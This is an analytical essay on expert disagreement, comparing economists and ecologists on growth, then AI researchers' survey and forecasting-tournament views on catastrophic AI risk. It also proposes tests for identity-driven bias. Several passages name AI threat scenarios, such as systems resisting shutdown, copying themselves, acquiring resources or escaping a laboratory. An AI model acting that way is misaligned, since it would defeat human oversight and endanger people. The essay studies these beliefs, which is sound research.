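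Training also affects what researchers conclude from the same evidence. The economist William Nordhaus cited a well-known scientific review of climate tipping points, which are changes that a small amount of extra warming could set off, such as the destruction of the Amazon rainforest. He used the review to justify leaving tipping points out of his estimates of economic damage, partly because the most important ones seemed to need 3°C of warming or more. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) cites the same review to argue that economists are wrong to assume that warming will trigger no tipping points before 2100.

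Economists and ecologists also disagree because each field trusts its own measurements. Some economists have estimated the cost of warming by comparing incomes in hot and cold places today. A climate scientist would consider this weak evidence about a planet hotter than any that people have lived on. Economists, in turn, consider a forecast of ecological damage incomplete until it accounts for how people would respond. Both objections are reasonable, and such differences can keep two careful people disagreeing for a long time, as Anna and Ben's opinions of the agency did.

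Values also play a part. In the 2015 survey, researchers' left-right politics predicted their answers to all 16 general statements about growth, and were usually the strongest predictor. Some statements were about priorities, such as whether a more equal income distribution matters more than growth. But politics also predicted whether researchers thought technology could solve every environmental problem caused by growth, which is a factual question. When Drews asked why researchers disagree, 31 percent of those who gave a reason mentioned ideology, values or worldviews, about twice as many as mentioned their disciplines.

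Values may also explain why researchers' views vary by nationality. In the 2021 survey, researchers from richer countries were more sceptical of green growth, although North Americans were less sceptical than Europeans. A researcher who has seen growth lift her neighbours out of poverty may care about it more, but she also has different evidence of what it can do.

Politics can't explain the whole gap between the fields, however. With politics, age and publications held constant, the odds of preferring degrowth to green growth were about 38 times as high for ecological economists as for environmental economists. Moving from the political centre to the far left multiplied those odds by about 14. The figure of 38 is imprecise because very few environmental economists chose degrowth. But natural scientists and environmental social scientists also differed sharply from environmental economists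 with similar politics.

That difference could come from selection instead of training. Someone who already believes that growth is destroying nature has a good reason to become an ecological economist and little reason to become a growth theorist. The respondents answered the surveys long after they had chosen a field, so the results can't separate the two explanations. Economists who worked on both growth and the environment gave answers between the two camps. Drews thinks the more likely reason is that this group mixes mainstream economists with critics of the mainstream, though training in both subjects might bring people closer to the middle.

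In the 2015 survey, researchers who had published more on growth and the environment answered the general statements much as other researchers did, though they were somewhat more likely to think that growth will end. Those who had published more on growth in general were slightly more positive about its benefits on a few questions. These are average effects of expertise, and Drews did not report whether left-wing and right-wing researchers, or economists and ecologists, were further apart among those who had published most. The disagreement between the fields is therefore not yet an established example of knowledge-linked polarization, even though both sides know a great deal.

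### Ehrlich and the economists write a paper

Ehrlich wrote *Are We Consuming Too Much?* (Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) with several of the economists on the other side of this disciplinary divide. The team of eleven included the economists Kenneth Arrow and Partha Dasgupta, the biologist Gretchen Daily, and Schneider, who had joined Ehrlich in offering Simon the second bet. The paper grew out of discussions between ecologists and economists and was meant to go some way towards reconciling the two fields' conflicting intuitions, according to a passage quoted in Economics and Compassion's *Are We Consuming Too Much?* (2011).

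They agreed on two ways to tell whether people consume too much. Under the first, consumption is excessive if it is higher today than on the path that maximizes total well-being over time, with future well-being discounted. Under the second, it is excessive if it leaves later generations with a lower standard of living. A society could pass one test and fail the other. For example, if it discounts the future heavily, the path that maximizes discounted well-being may leave its grandchildren poorer.

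Arrow and colleagues added up everything a country can use to support future living standards, including machines, education and natural resources, and checked whether the total per person was rising. They concluded that it was falling in some poor regions because investment in equipment and people was not making up for the loss of natural resources. The analysis supported ecologists' concern about depletion while also giving economists a way to count what people had built in return.

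Eleven people who chose to work together can't show what most members of their fields would accept. Their method also leaves open the hardest question, which is how much a natural resource is worth. Suppose a country loses a forest and builds roads worth $120 million. The country is richer if the forest was worth $100 million and poorer if it was worth $150 million. The forest's value depends on how easily something else could do what it did, so an economist and an ecologist can agree on the method and still disagree about whether the country is richer.

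## Does disagreement about catastrophic AI risk grow with expertise?

AI researchers have more training in common with one another than economists have with ecologists, but some think advanced AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, while others put the chance near zero. If they resemble the American public on climate change, the researchers who know most should be the most divided. Surveys show fairly well how widely researchers disagree, but provide much less evidence on how that disagreement varies with knowledge.

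### One long tail or two camps?

The most detailed recent figures come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* by AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 from people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023, and released the results in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

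The researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in the 2023 survey. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5 to 10 when few people have changed their minds. The average rose much less. It was 16.2 percent in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and about 18 percent in the later survey.

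In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers gave estimates of 1 percent or less, half gave 10 percent or less, and three-quarters gave 25 percent or less. The last column of the table divides each quarter of the researchers by the width of its range of estimates.

| Quarter of researchers | Range of estimates | Share of all researchers per percentage point |
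|---|---|---|
| Least worried | 0 to 1% | 25% |
| Second | 1 to 10% | 2.8% |
| Third | 10 to 25% | 1.7% |
| Most worried | 25 to 100% | 0.3% |

These estimates become steadily less common as they rise from near zero, which suggests one peak and a long tail rather than two opposed camps with few people in between. But dividing the respondents into quarters is too coarse to rule out a small second peak. If the other three quarters average about 0.5, 5 and 15 percent, the most worried quarter must average about 52 percent to bring the overall average to 18 percent. Some people in that quarter may have said 50 percent because they had no idea.

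Measuring disagreement in percentage points also understates it among people who are less worried. Moving from 1 to 10 percent multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 11, while moving from 10 to 25 percent multiplies them by only 3. Two researchers who put the risk at 0.1 and 1 percent differ by less than one percentage point, but the second thinks catastrophe is ten times as likely.

Many of these estimates are probably not firm opinions. The same researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but answered 2098 when AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation. Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. Someone who had thought hard about a 10 percent chance of extinction would seem to have good reason to make it their main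 concern, although a researcher can give that estimate and still worry more about deepfakes.

The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Asked which pace would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster one, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions differ, so the results don't show how much opinion has changed.

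The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey of the panel from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10 percent if it is rapid.

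So experts can agree about how dangerous a given system would be and still disagree about the overall risk. Suppose two experts accept these medians and treat slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. One thinks rapid progress is 80 percent likely and the other 20 percent. The first should put the risk at 8.4 percent (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) and the second at 3.6 percent.

The medians don't show how far apart the panel's members are on catastrophe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the panel's questions at that time, roughly half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

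### Two kinds of expertise

Expertise in AI can mean skill in machine learning, the craft of training systems on data, or knowledge of the safety literature, which is about how advanced systems could escape human control and how to prevent it. Many people have only one of these. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent, compares this to software development, where a good developer is not necessarily an expert on security.

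Sceptics can object that knowing a literature doesn't mean knowing whether it is right. An astrologer knows more astrology than an astronomer does, but is no better at judging whether the planets affect people's lives. Climate scientists can point to decades of measurements of global warming, whereas AI safety researchers have to base their case partly on systems that don't exist yet, so the dispute is also about which kind of expert to trust.

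How a survey defines expertise affects who gets into it. AI Impacts selects people by where they publish, regardless of what they know about safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge or experience of identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions on AI governance and risk. People who don't believe the risks are real rarely work on them for that long, so such a sample will tend to leave sceptics out.

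In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), machine learning researchers rated their familiarity with AI safety as moderate on average, and 68 percent thought it deserved a higher priority, compared with 47 percent in a similar survey from 2016. But the 2021 survey defined safety broadly enough to include making ordinary systems more robust, so a researcher could be very familiar with safety in this sense without ever having read an argument about human extinction.

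### Field's survey

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Participants rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from the safety literature. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. Another was "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising systems more capable than people.

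Participants also rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for six of them. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
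| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differ most on whether people exaggerate the risks and could always switch off a dangerous system, and much less on whether advanced systems will try to preserve themselves. Safety researchers are also more confident in existing methods, so some of the disagreement is about an ordinary technical forecast.

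Field found two clusters of correlated beliefs. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect self-preservation drives and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

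These clusters group correlated beliefs, which can come from two hostile camps of people or from a single spectrum with most people near the middle. Answers to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated were less divided than an even spread over the scale. Their standard deviation was 1.19, compared with 1.41 for an even spread and 2 if half the participants had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed. Forty-three percent agreed with this statement and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned, so at least 20 percent agreed with both, although the two statements belong to opposite clusters.

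Participants who knew the safety terms better were more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 percent thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Participants more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. This correlation was modest, at -0.23, so familiarity predicts only about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

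The comparison with safety researchers rests on very few people. Field reports that they made up 9.3 percent of the sample, or about ten people. But all nine of their average scores are multiples of one-seventh, rounded to two decimals (1.57 is 11/7, for instance), so the table probably covers only seven. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. A difference of 1.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance even with seven people, but seven colleagues with similar reading lists can't represent safety researchers in general.

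Those seven could also account for much of the correlation with familiarity. If their self-rated knowledge of instrumental convergence was about two points higher than everyone else's on the five-point scale, their answers alone would produce a correlation of roughly -0.15, even if familiarity made no difference among the other participants. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers.

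Participants rated their own familiarity and were not tested. Field's figures for familiarity with instrumental convergence are also inconsistent. According to the abstract, only 21 percent had heard of it, but a table shows that 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. The body of the article describes the 21 percent as those who knew the idea well or fairly well. On that reading, another 16 percent knew a little about it, and the abstract understates how many had heard of it.

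The figures may overstate machine learning researchers' ignorance of safety. Almost everyone knew logistic regression, a standard statistical method, but 43 percent were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a machine learning term that Field considers about as specialized as the safety term instrumental convergence.

### More concern is not more division

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. This is the deficit model applied to AI researchers, and the limited data fit it, with a main effect in which researchers more familiar with safety research were more concerned on average. Knowledge-linked polarization would require an interaction, in which the link between familiarity and concern depends on identity, and Field did not test for one.

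The main effect may not come from learning either. People who already fear an AI catastrophe have more reason to read about it, and the most frightened may make it their job. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how strong this kind of selection can be. Before hearing the speakers at a Harvard University discussion of AI risk, audience members put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average. That was about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023, though the two surveys differed in wording and date. A survey that counted attendance at such events as knowledge would find that knowledgeable people are far more worried, even if the events changed nobody's mind.

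Field also ran a small experiment, which avoids this problem. Participants read one of four short passages: three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people finished this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. Field thinks participants may have been defensive, but a researcher who has thought about AI for years has little reason to change her mind after five minutes of reading.

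The two kinds of expertise could increase disagreement even without group loyalty. In Field's survey, the more worried participants knew slightly less about machine learning. If reading about AI safety makes people more worried and engineering experience makes them less worried, the views of the two kinds of specialists will diverge as they learn, as those of economists and ecologists may have done. The survey can't show whether either kind of learning has this effect.

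### What a proper test would need

To look for the interaction, researchers would need a measure of identity that doesn't depend on what a person thinks about AI risk. Using the "tool" and "agent" clusters to predict beliefs about AI would be circular, because the clusters consist of such beliefs. Political outlook would be better, as would the social circle a person belonged to before considering the question. A person's current employer is a poorer choice, because worried people may move into safety work and unworried people into building products.

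The test would also need separate quizzes on machine learning and on safety research, and a scale for measuring disagreement that is chosen in advance. Suppose that researchers in one social circle estimate the risk at 4 percent on average if they know little and 20 percent if they know a lot, while those in another estimate it at 2 and 10 percent. The gap grows from 2 percentage points to 10, but the first circle's estimate is twice the second's at both levels of knowledge. Disagreement therefore grows if we subtract the estimates and stays the same if we divide them. If estimates are as unevenly spread as those in the AI Impacts survey, the choice of scale could determine whether the test finds that disagreement grows with expertise.

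Existing breakdowns by career fall well short of showing whether disagreement grows with expertise. Field reports that academics had the most machine learning experience (a median of about five years), but does not relate experience to concern. Portfolio gives the AI Impacts results only for the sample as a whole, so they don't show whether senior or highly cited researchers disagree with each other more than other researchers do, or whether subfields differ. They also don't show what happens to disagreement as people spend more time on the question, which matters more than citations because a much-cited expert on image recognition may have thought very little about human extinction.

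Comparing researchers by employer is hard because those at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to and are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of these companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. But Palisade Research, the non-profit that ran the interviews, found people through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety team members are overrepresented.

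Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun show that similar training doesn't guarantee agreement. They shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's leading systems. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Hinton told the BBC in 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone, possibly within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him. He and Bengio co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the possibility that AI systems take over AI research and improve faster and faster. LeCun put the chance of catastrophe below 1 percent in a 2023 post that Field cites.

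Differences in technical skill are unlikely to explain this split, but many other differences could, including different expectations about future systems and different friends. Three people are too few to show which explanation is right. They are also a misleading sample, since people often mention them together partly because they disagree.

### Does knowledge of AI divide the public by party?

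Recent polls show widespread concern about AI among Americans, but the published totals don't show how far apart Democrats and Republicans are, or whether the gap is wider among informed people. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults. Fifty-three percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought the same of AI becoming too advanced for people to control.

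NDTV mentions a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, in which 83 percent of Americans favoured regulating or slowing AI development. Agreement this broad limits the partisan gap to at most 34 points (100 percent against 66) if Democrats and Republicans each made up half the sample. But the question was about policy, and people can favour regulation because they fear for their jobs rather than because they fear extinction.

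On average, experts are more optimistic about AI than the public on some questions and more pessimistic on others. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, according to Portfolio. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's experts were also more likely than the public to expect a serious accident or attack. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 35 percent for the public. Experts may be more hopeful because they know more about AI, or because people who like AI are more likely to work on it.

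To find out whether knowledge widens a partisan gap, pollsters would have to give people a factual quiz on AI, record their party, and ask about a specific claim, such as whether AI systems could escape human control. If the account of the HPV vaccine is right, the gap should widen with knowledge only once people associate each party with a different answer. Pollsters could start asking before that happens, which researchers on climate change could not do.

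## What would distinguish identity protection from reasonable divergence among AI researchers?

AI researchers' disagreement about catastrophe could come from identity protection, reasonable divergence, or researchers choosing work that suits views they already held. A single survey would give much the same results in all three cases. The explanations predict different responses when something changes, such as the name on an argument or the researcher's employer.

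| Test | Identity protection predicts | Reasonable divergence predicts | Self-selection alone predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the author or laboratory named on an argument | Readers favour their own side's name, even if they can check the argument | Names matter less when readers can check the argument | Names make no difference |
| Rate a study's method before and after seeing its result | Ratings fall too far after unwelcome results | Ratings fall only as far as surprise justifies | Ratings don't depend on whether results are welcome |
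| Compare belief change with stated likelihood ratios | People move less than promised on unwelcome evidence | People move about as far as promised | People move about as far as promised |
| Score near-term forecasts | Each side's errors suit its position | Errors reflect what each side had read | Errors reflect the temperament that led people to each side |
| Follow people who change employer or field | Views shift towards new colleagues' views | Views shift when people meet new evidence | Views differ before the move |
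| Ask neutral technical questions as well | Bias appears only on AI risk | Similar habits appear on other subjects | Similar habits appear on other subjects |

### Eleven against eleven

The fullest evidence on AI comes from a debate that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

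Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, not to anything the sceptics had said. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

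In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics and the concerned participants changed their views little, and lack of effort doesn't explain why. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well, though with gaps. A reader commenting on the results noticed that the sceptics had left out one of the concerned group's main points, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

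It is also not unusual for experts to keep their views after working with an opponent. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, when asked whether anyone had changed their mind, about 34 percent of researchers in such projects described some change, 24 percent described none, and the rest said it was complicated.

Experts also changed their estimates less than newcomers at the Harvard discussion of AI risk in March 2026. Fifteen audience members had heard only a little about the subject. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, nine of them raised their estimates, and the group's average rose by 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs. We would expect this if the experts had already taken the arguments into account, but also if they were defending a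 settled position.

### Whose opinion counts

To test for loyalty more directly, one could repeat Javdani and Chang's experiment on economists, this time giving AI researchers an argument about AI. Half the participants might be told that a safety charity wrote the argument, and the other half that an AI company's product team did. Concerned researchers would show bias if they rated the argument lower when it was attributed to the company, and sceptics if they rated it lower when it was attributed to the charity.

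As with economists, a difference could also reflect reasonable views about who is reliable. Some participants should therefore get an argument they can check completely, such as a short proof or an experiment they can rerun, because they would then have little reason to care who wrote it.

The debate offers only indirect evidence on this, from questions about what would change people's minds. For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6 percent. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change their estimates. If the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction rose to at least 5 percent, the median sceptic's would rise tenfold to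 1 percent.

The concerned group would also respond to a change of mind among superforecasters, which may make the sceptics look more tribal. But the two questions aren't equivalent, because safety researchers who halved their estimates would be moving towards the sceptics' view, and the sceptics would learn little from that agreement. A fair comparison would also ask how the sceptics would respond if safety researchers became more worried.

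Rosenberg and colleagues think people would follow their peers mainly because a change of mind among people they trust would be a sign of new evidence. They acknowledge that a wish to conform could produce the same answers.

### Objections made in advance

An experimenter could test whether researchers criticize a study's methods because they dislike its result. The researchers would rate the plan for a study, such as a test of whether AI systems resist being shut down, before and after learning the result.

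A surprising result can reasonably change a researcher's rating of a study to some extent, so the experimenter should also ask participants at the start how each possible result would affect their rating. Someone who later lowers her rating much more than she predicted is probably reacting to the conclusion. The experimenter would need to show sceptics an alarming result and concerned researchers a reassuring one.

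The debate didn't include this test, but some participants stated their objections in advance. One question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A sceptic, called James in the study, said that a "yes" would not show that disaster was likely. The abilities might be very weak, the systems might not harm anyone, and people would probably respond by improving safeguards.

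On the other side, Zoe, a concerned participant, said that a "yes" would make her slightly less worried, because it would show that testers were good enough to catch the problem by 2030. Either comment would sound like an excuse if it came only after the result. Both participants commented beforehand, so researchers can check whether their later reactions match what they said.

### Promised changes of mind

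The same question shows how to compare people's changes of mind with their own likelihood ratios. Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, each said how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer was "yes". The researchers then worked out what each should believe if it was "no".

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the time | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Estimate if the answer is "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% |
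| Estimate if the answer is "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% |
| Implied likelihood ratio for "yes" | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The last row divides the odds after a "yes" by the odds before it. For Yael, 0.439 divided by 0.297 is about 1.5. If the answer is "no" and she stays at 22.9 percent, she will have fallen short of her own standard, as Tetlock's hedgehogs did. Blake will have fallen short of his if he finds a reason to become less worried after a "yes". Researchers can run this test without agreeing on the true risk.

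The Forecasting Research Institute has published the participants' conditional forecasts in its *adversarial-collab* data package. Nearly all the questions resolve by 2030, so researchers could then ask the same people again and check whether they changed their views as they said they would.

However, the promises are rough. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions, and their answers could change a lot when they took longer. One question was about two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37 percent if this happened. In the version that took about an hour, the figure was 17 percent, which was below the group's starting point. Different wording may explain some of the change. A person can also pass the test too easily by saying at the start that nothing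 will change her mind.

The near-term questions explained little of the disagreement. Blake and Yael were 22.7 points apart. On one of the best questions the participants found, a "yes" would widen that gap to about 30 points and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. Since both thought "no" was more likely, they could expect to end up about one point closer, or roughly 5 percent of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single question could explain about 5 to 10 percent of the disagreement. Several surprising answers together might explain more, but they did not ask how people would respond to that.

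Arithmetic partly explains this small share, though it may look like stubbornness. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that she will later put it at 1 percent or higher. If she did, the average estimate she expects to hold later would be higher than her current one.

The two groups also disagreed mostly about what happens after 2030. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI within the next thousand years at 30 percent, compared with the concerned group's 40 percent. People who were simply defending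 the view that AI is harmless would probably not concede that much.

### Forecasts that have come due

Most of the sceptics in the debate came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent, and neither group persuaded the other much.

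By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Accuracy so far therefore gives little reason to trust the more worried forecasters' view of the risk over the less worried ones', or the reverse.

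The two groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
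| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The concerned experts predicted too little progress, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were exaggerating to support their side. The superforecasters' larger errors fit a sceptical position, which could indicate bias, but they could also come from a general habit of expecting slow change.

The tournament's questions on green technology allow a rough version of the neutral-question test. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also more optimistic about the price of clean hydrogen, and again less accurate. Superforecasters therefore expected slower progress than experts on both AI and green technology, which made them less accurate on the first and more accurate on the second. That looks more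 like a general tendency to expect slower progress than a bias specific to AI. However, the experts on the two subjects were probably different people, and green technology isn't politically neutral.

The AI results favour the experts less than they seem to. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast AI was improving overall, so together they provide little more evidence than one or two independent outcomes would. They are also evidence about how capable AI will become, and a person can be right about that and wrong about whether AI will kill everyone.

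A better test would ask the same AI researchers about both AI risk and unrelated technical questions. In the debate, concerned participants gave more weight than sceptics to theoretical arguments with many steps. Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that this is a difference in worldview only if the participants reason the same way about other subjects. If they give such arguments more weight only when the subject is AI risk, it may be special pleading. The same goes for a sceptic who demands real-world demonstrations of danger from AI but accepts theory elsewhere.

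### If both camps moved together

The Olympiad result surprised experts and superforecasters, so it would be useful to know whether both groups became more worried afterwards. The tournament can't show this, because its participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022. AI Impacts also collected its latest survey answers before the advances and incidents of 2025 and 2026.

Repeated surveys of the same people are better suited to the question. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched its panel of 339 experts in November 2025, to survey roughly once a month. The panel's 2026 medians for catastrophe combine all the experts, so they don't show whether concerned and sceptical members have moved in the same direction. To find out, the Institute could divide members by their early estimates and compare how each group's views changed after a particular advance or incident. It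 should average at least two early estimates for each member, because people who give an unusually high or low answer once tend to give a less extreme one next time, even if nothing has happened.

Suppose an AI system escapes from a laboratory, and both camps think such an escape is four times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Someone who began at 25 percent should go up to 57 percent, and someone who began at 0.1 percent should go up to 0.4 percent. The gap between them more than doubles in percentage points even though both multiplied their odds by four, so a survey should compare changes in odds as well.

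If the sceptics did raise their estimates like this, it would count against pure identity protection, because they would be accepting evidence that helps the other side. The same would be true of concerned researchers who became less worried after reassuring news. However, loyal people might also change their views in this way if leaders on both sides changed their minds first. Nor would the changes settle who is right. In the example, both people responded correctly to the escape and still disagree enormously, because they started from different estimates and the escape doesn't show which one was sensible.

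Movement in opposite directions wouldn't prove bias either. The debate participants considered what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. Ten said this would make an AI catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Both groups were split. Rapid growth could mean that AI has become dangerously powerful, or that people have learned to control it.

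Some advances may not change either camp's estimate of the risk much. When the debaters considered AI systems solving new mathematical problems by 2030, the concerned group's median estimate was 20 percent if this happened and 24 percent if it didn't. The sceptics' median hardly changed. A researcher who hardly changes her estimate after a mathematical breakthrough may therefore be responding much as she would have predicted.

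### Jobs and money

Following people who change jobs could separate self-selection from the other explanations. Suppose a university researcher joins an AI company and becomes less worried. If her worry was already falling before she applied, self-selection is the likelier explanation. If it fell only after she arrived, she may have learned something reassuring about how the company tests its systems, or come to like colleagues who aren't worried. Researchers could ask what persuaded her and see whether it also persuades people who don't work there. They could also ask her again after she leaves, when she would probably still hold a belief based on evidence but might have dropped one that mostly helped her fit in.

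The same questions apply to an engineer who joins a safety organization and becomes more worried. In both cases, the first interview has to happen before the person starts looking for a new job, so a study would need to follow a large group for years.

A new job also brings financial interests, which are different from identity. An employee of an AI company may own shares that would lose value if governments restricted AI, and a safety researcher's salary may depend on donors who think AI is dangerous. It isn't always obvious which belief is more profitable, since a company could benefit from warnings about AI that make its products sound powerful.

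Career stakes can bias researchers even when no money is involved. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that safety researchers have more reason to be biased than superforecasters, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1 percent to 2 or 3 percent. That may be true of superforecasters, but to change her mind, a sceptic who has spent twenty years building AI systems would have to accept that her life's work might be dangerous.

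To separate money from identity, researchers could compare colleagues who have the same friends but are paid differently, some partly in shares and others only in salary. If money matters, the two groups' views should differ, and the shareholders' views should change when they sell. If identity matters more, colleagues' views should follow their friends'. Here too, researchers would have to measure beliefs beforehand. A motive alone isn't evidence of bias. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety, paid for the debate, and the speaker at the Harvard event co-wrote the study of how it changed people's minds. Those are reasons to check the methods carefully, as with a survey paid for by an AI company, but not to reject the results.

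All these explanations can be true of the same person. Suppose a student puts the risk at 20 percent and joins a safety organization because of it. After a year of reading, she is at 30 percent. She says that a particular reassuring result would bring her back to 20, but when it arrives she stops at 25, perhaps because her colleagues would be disappointed or her funding depends on the risk seeming high. The job can't have caused her original estimate of 20 percent, and the rise to 30 may reflect what she read. Only the 5 points she failed to give up suggest that loyalty or money influenced her. Similarly, a sceptic at an AI company could say that an alarming result would move him from 1 percent to 5, then stop at 2 when it arrives.
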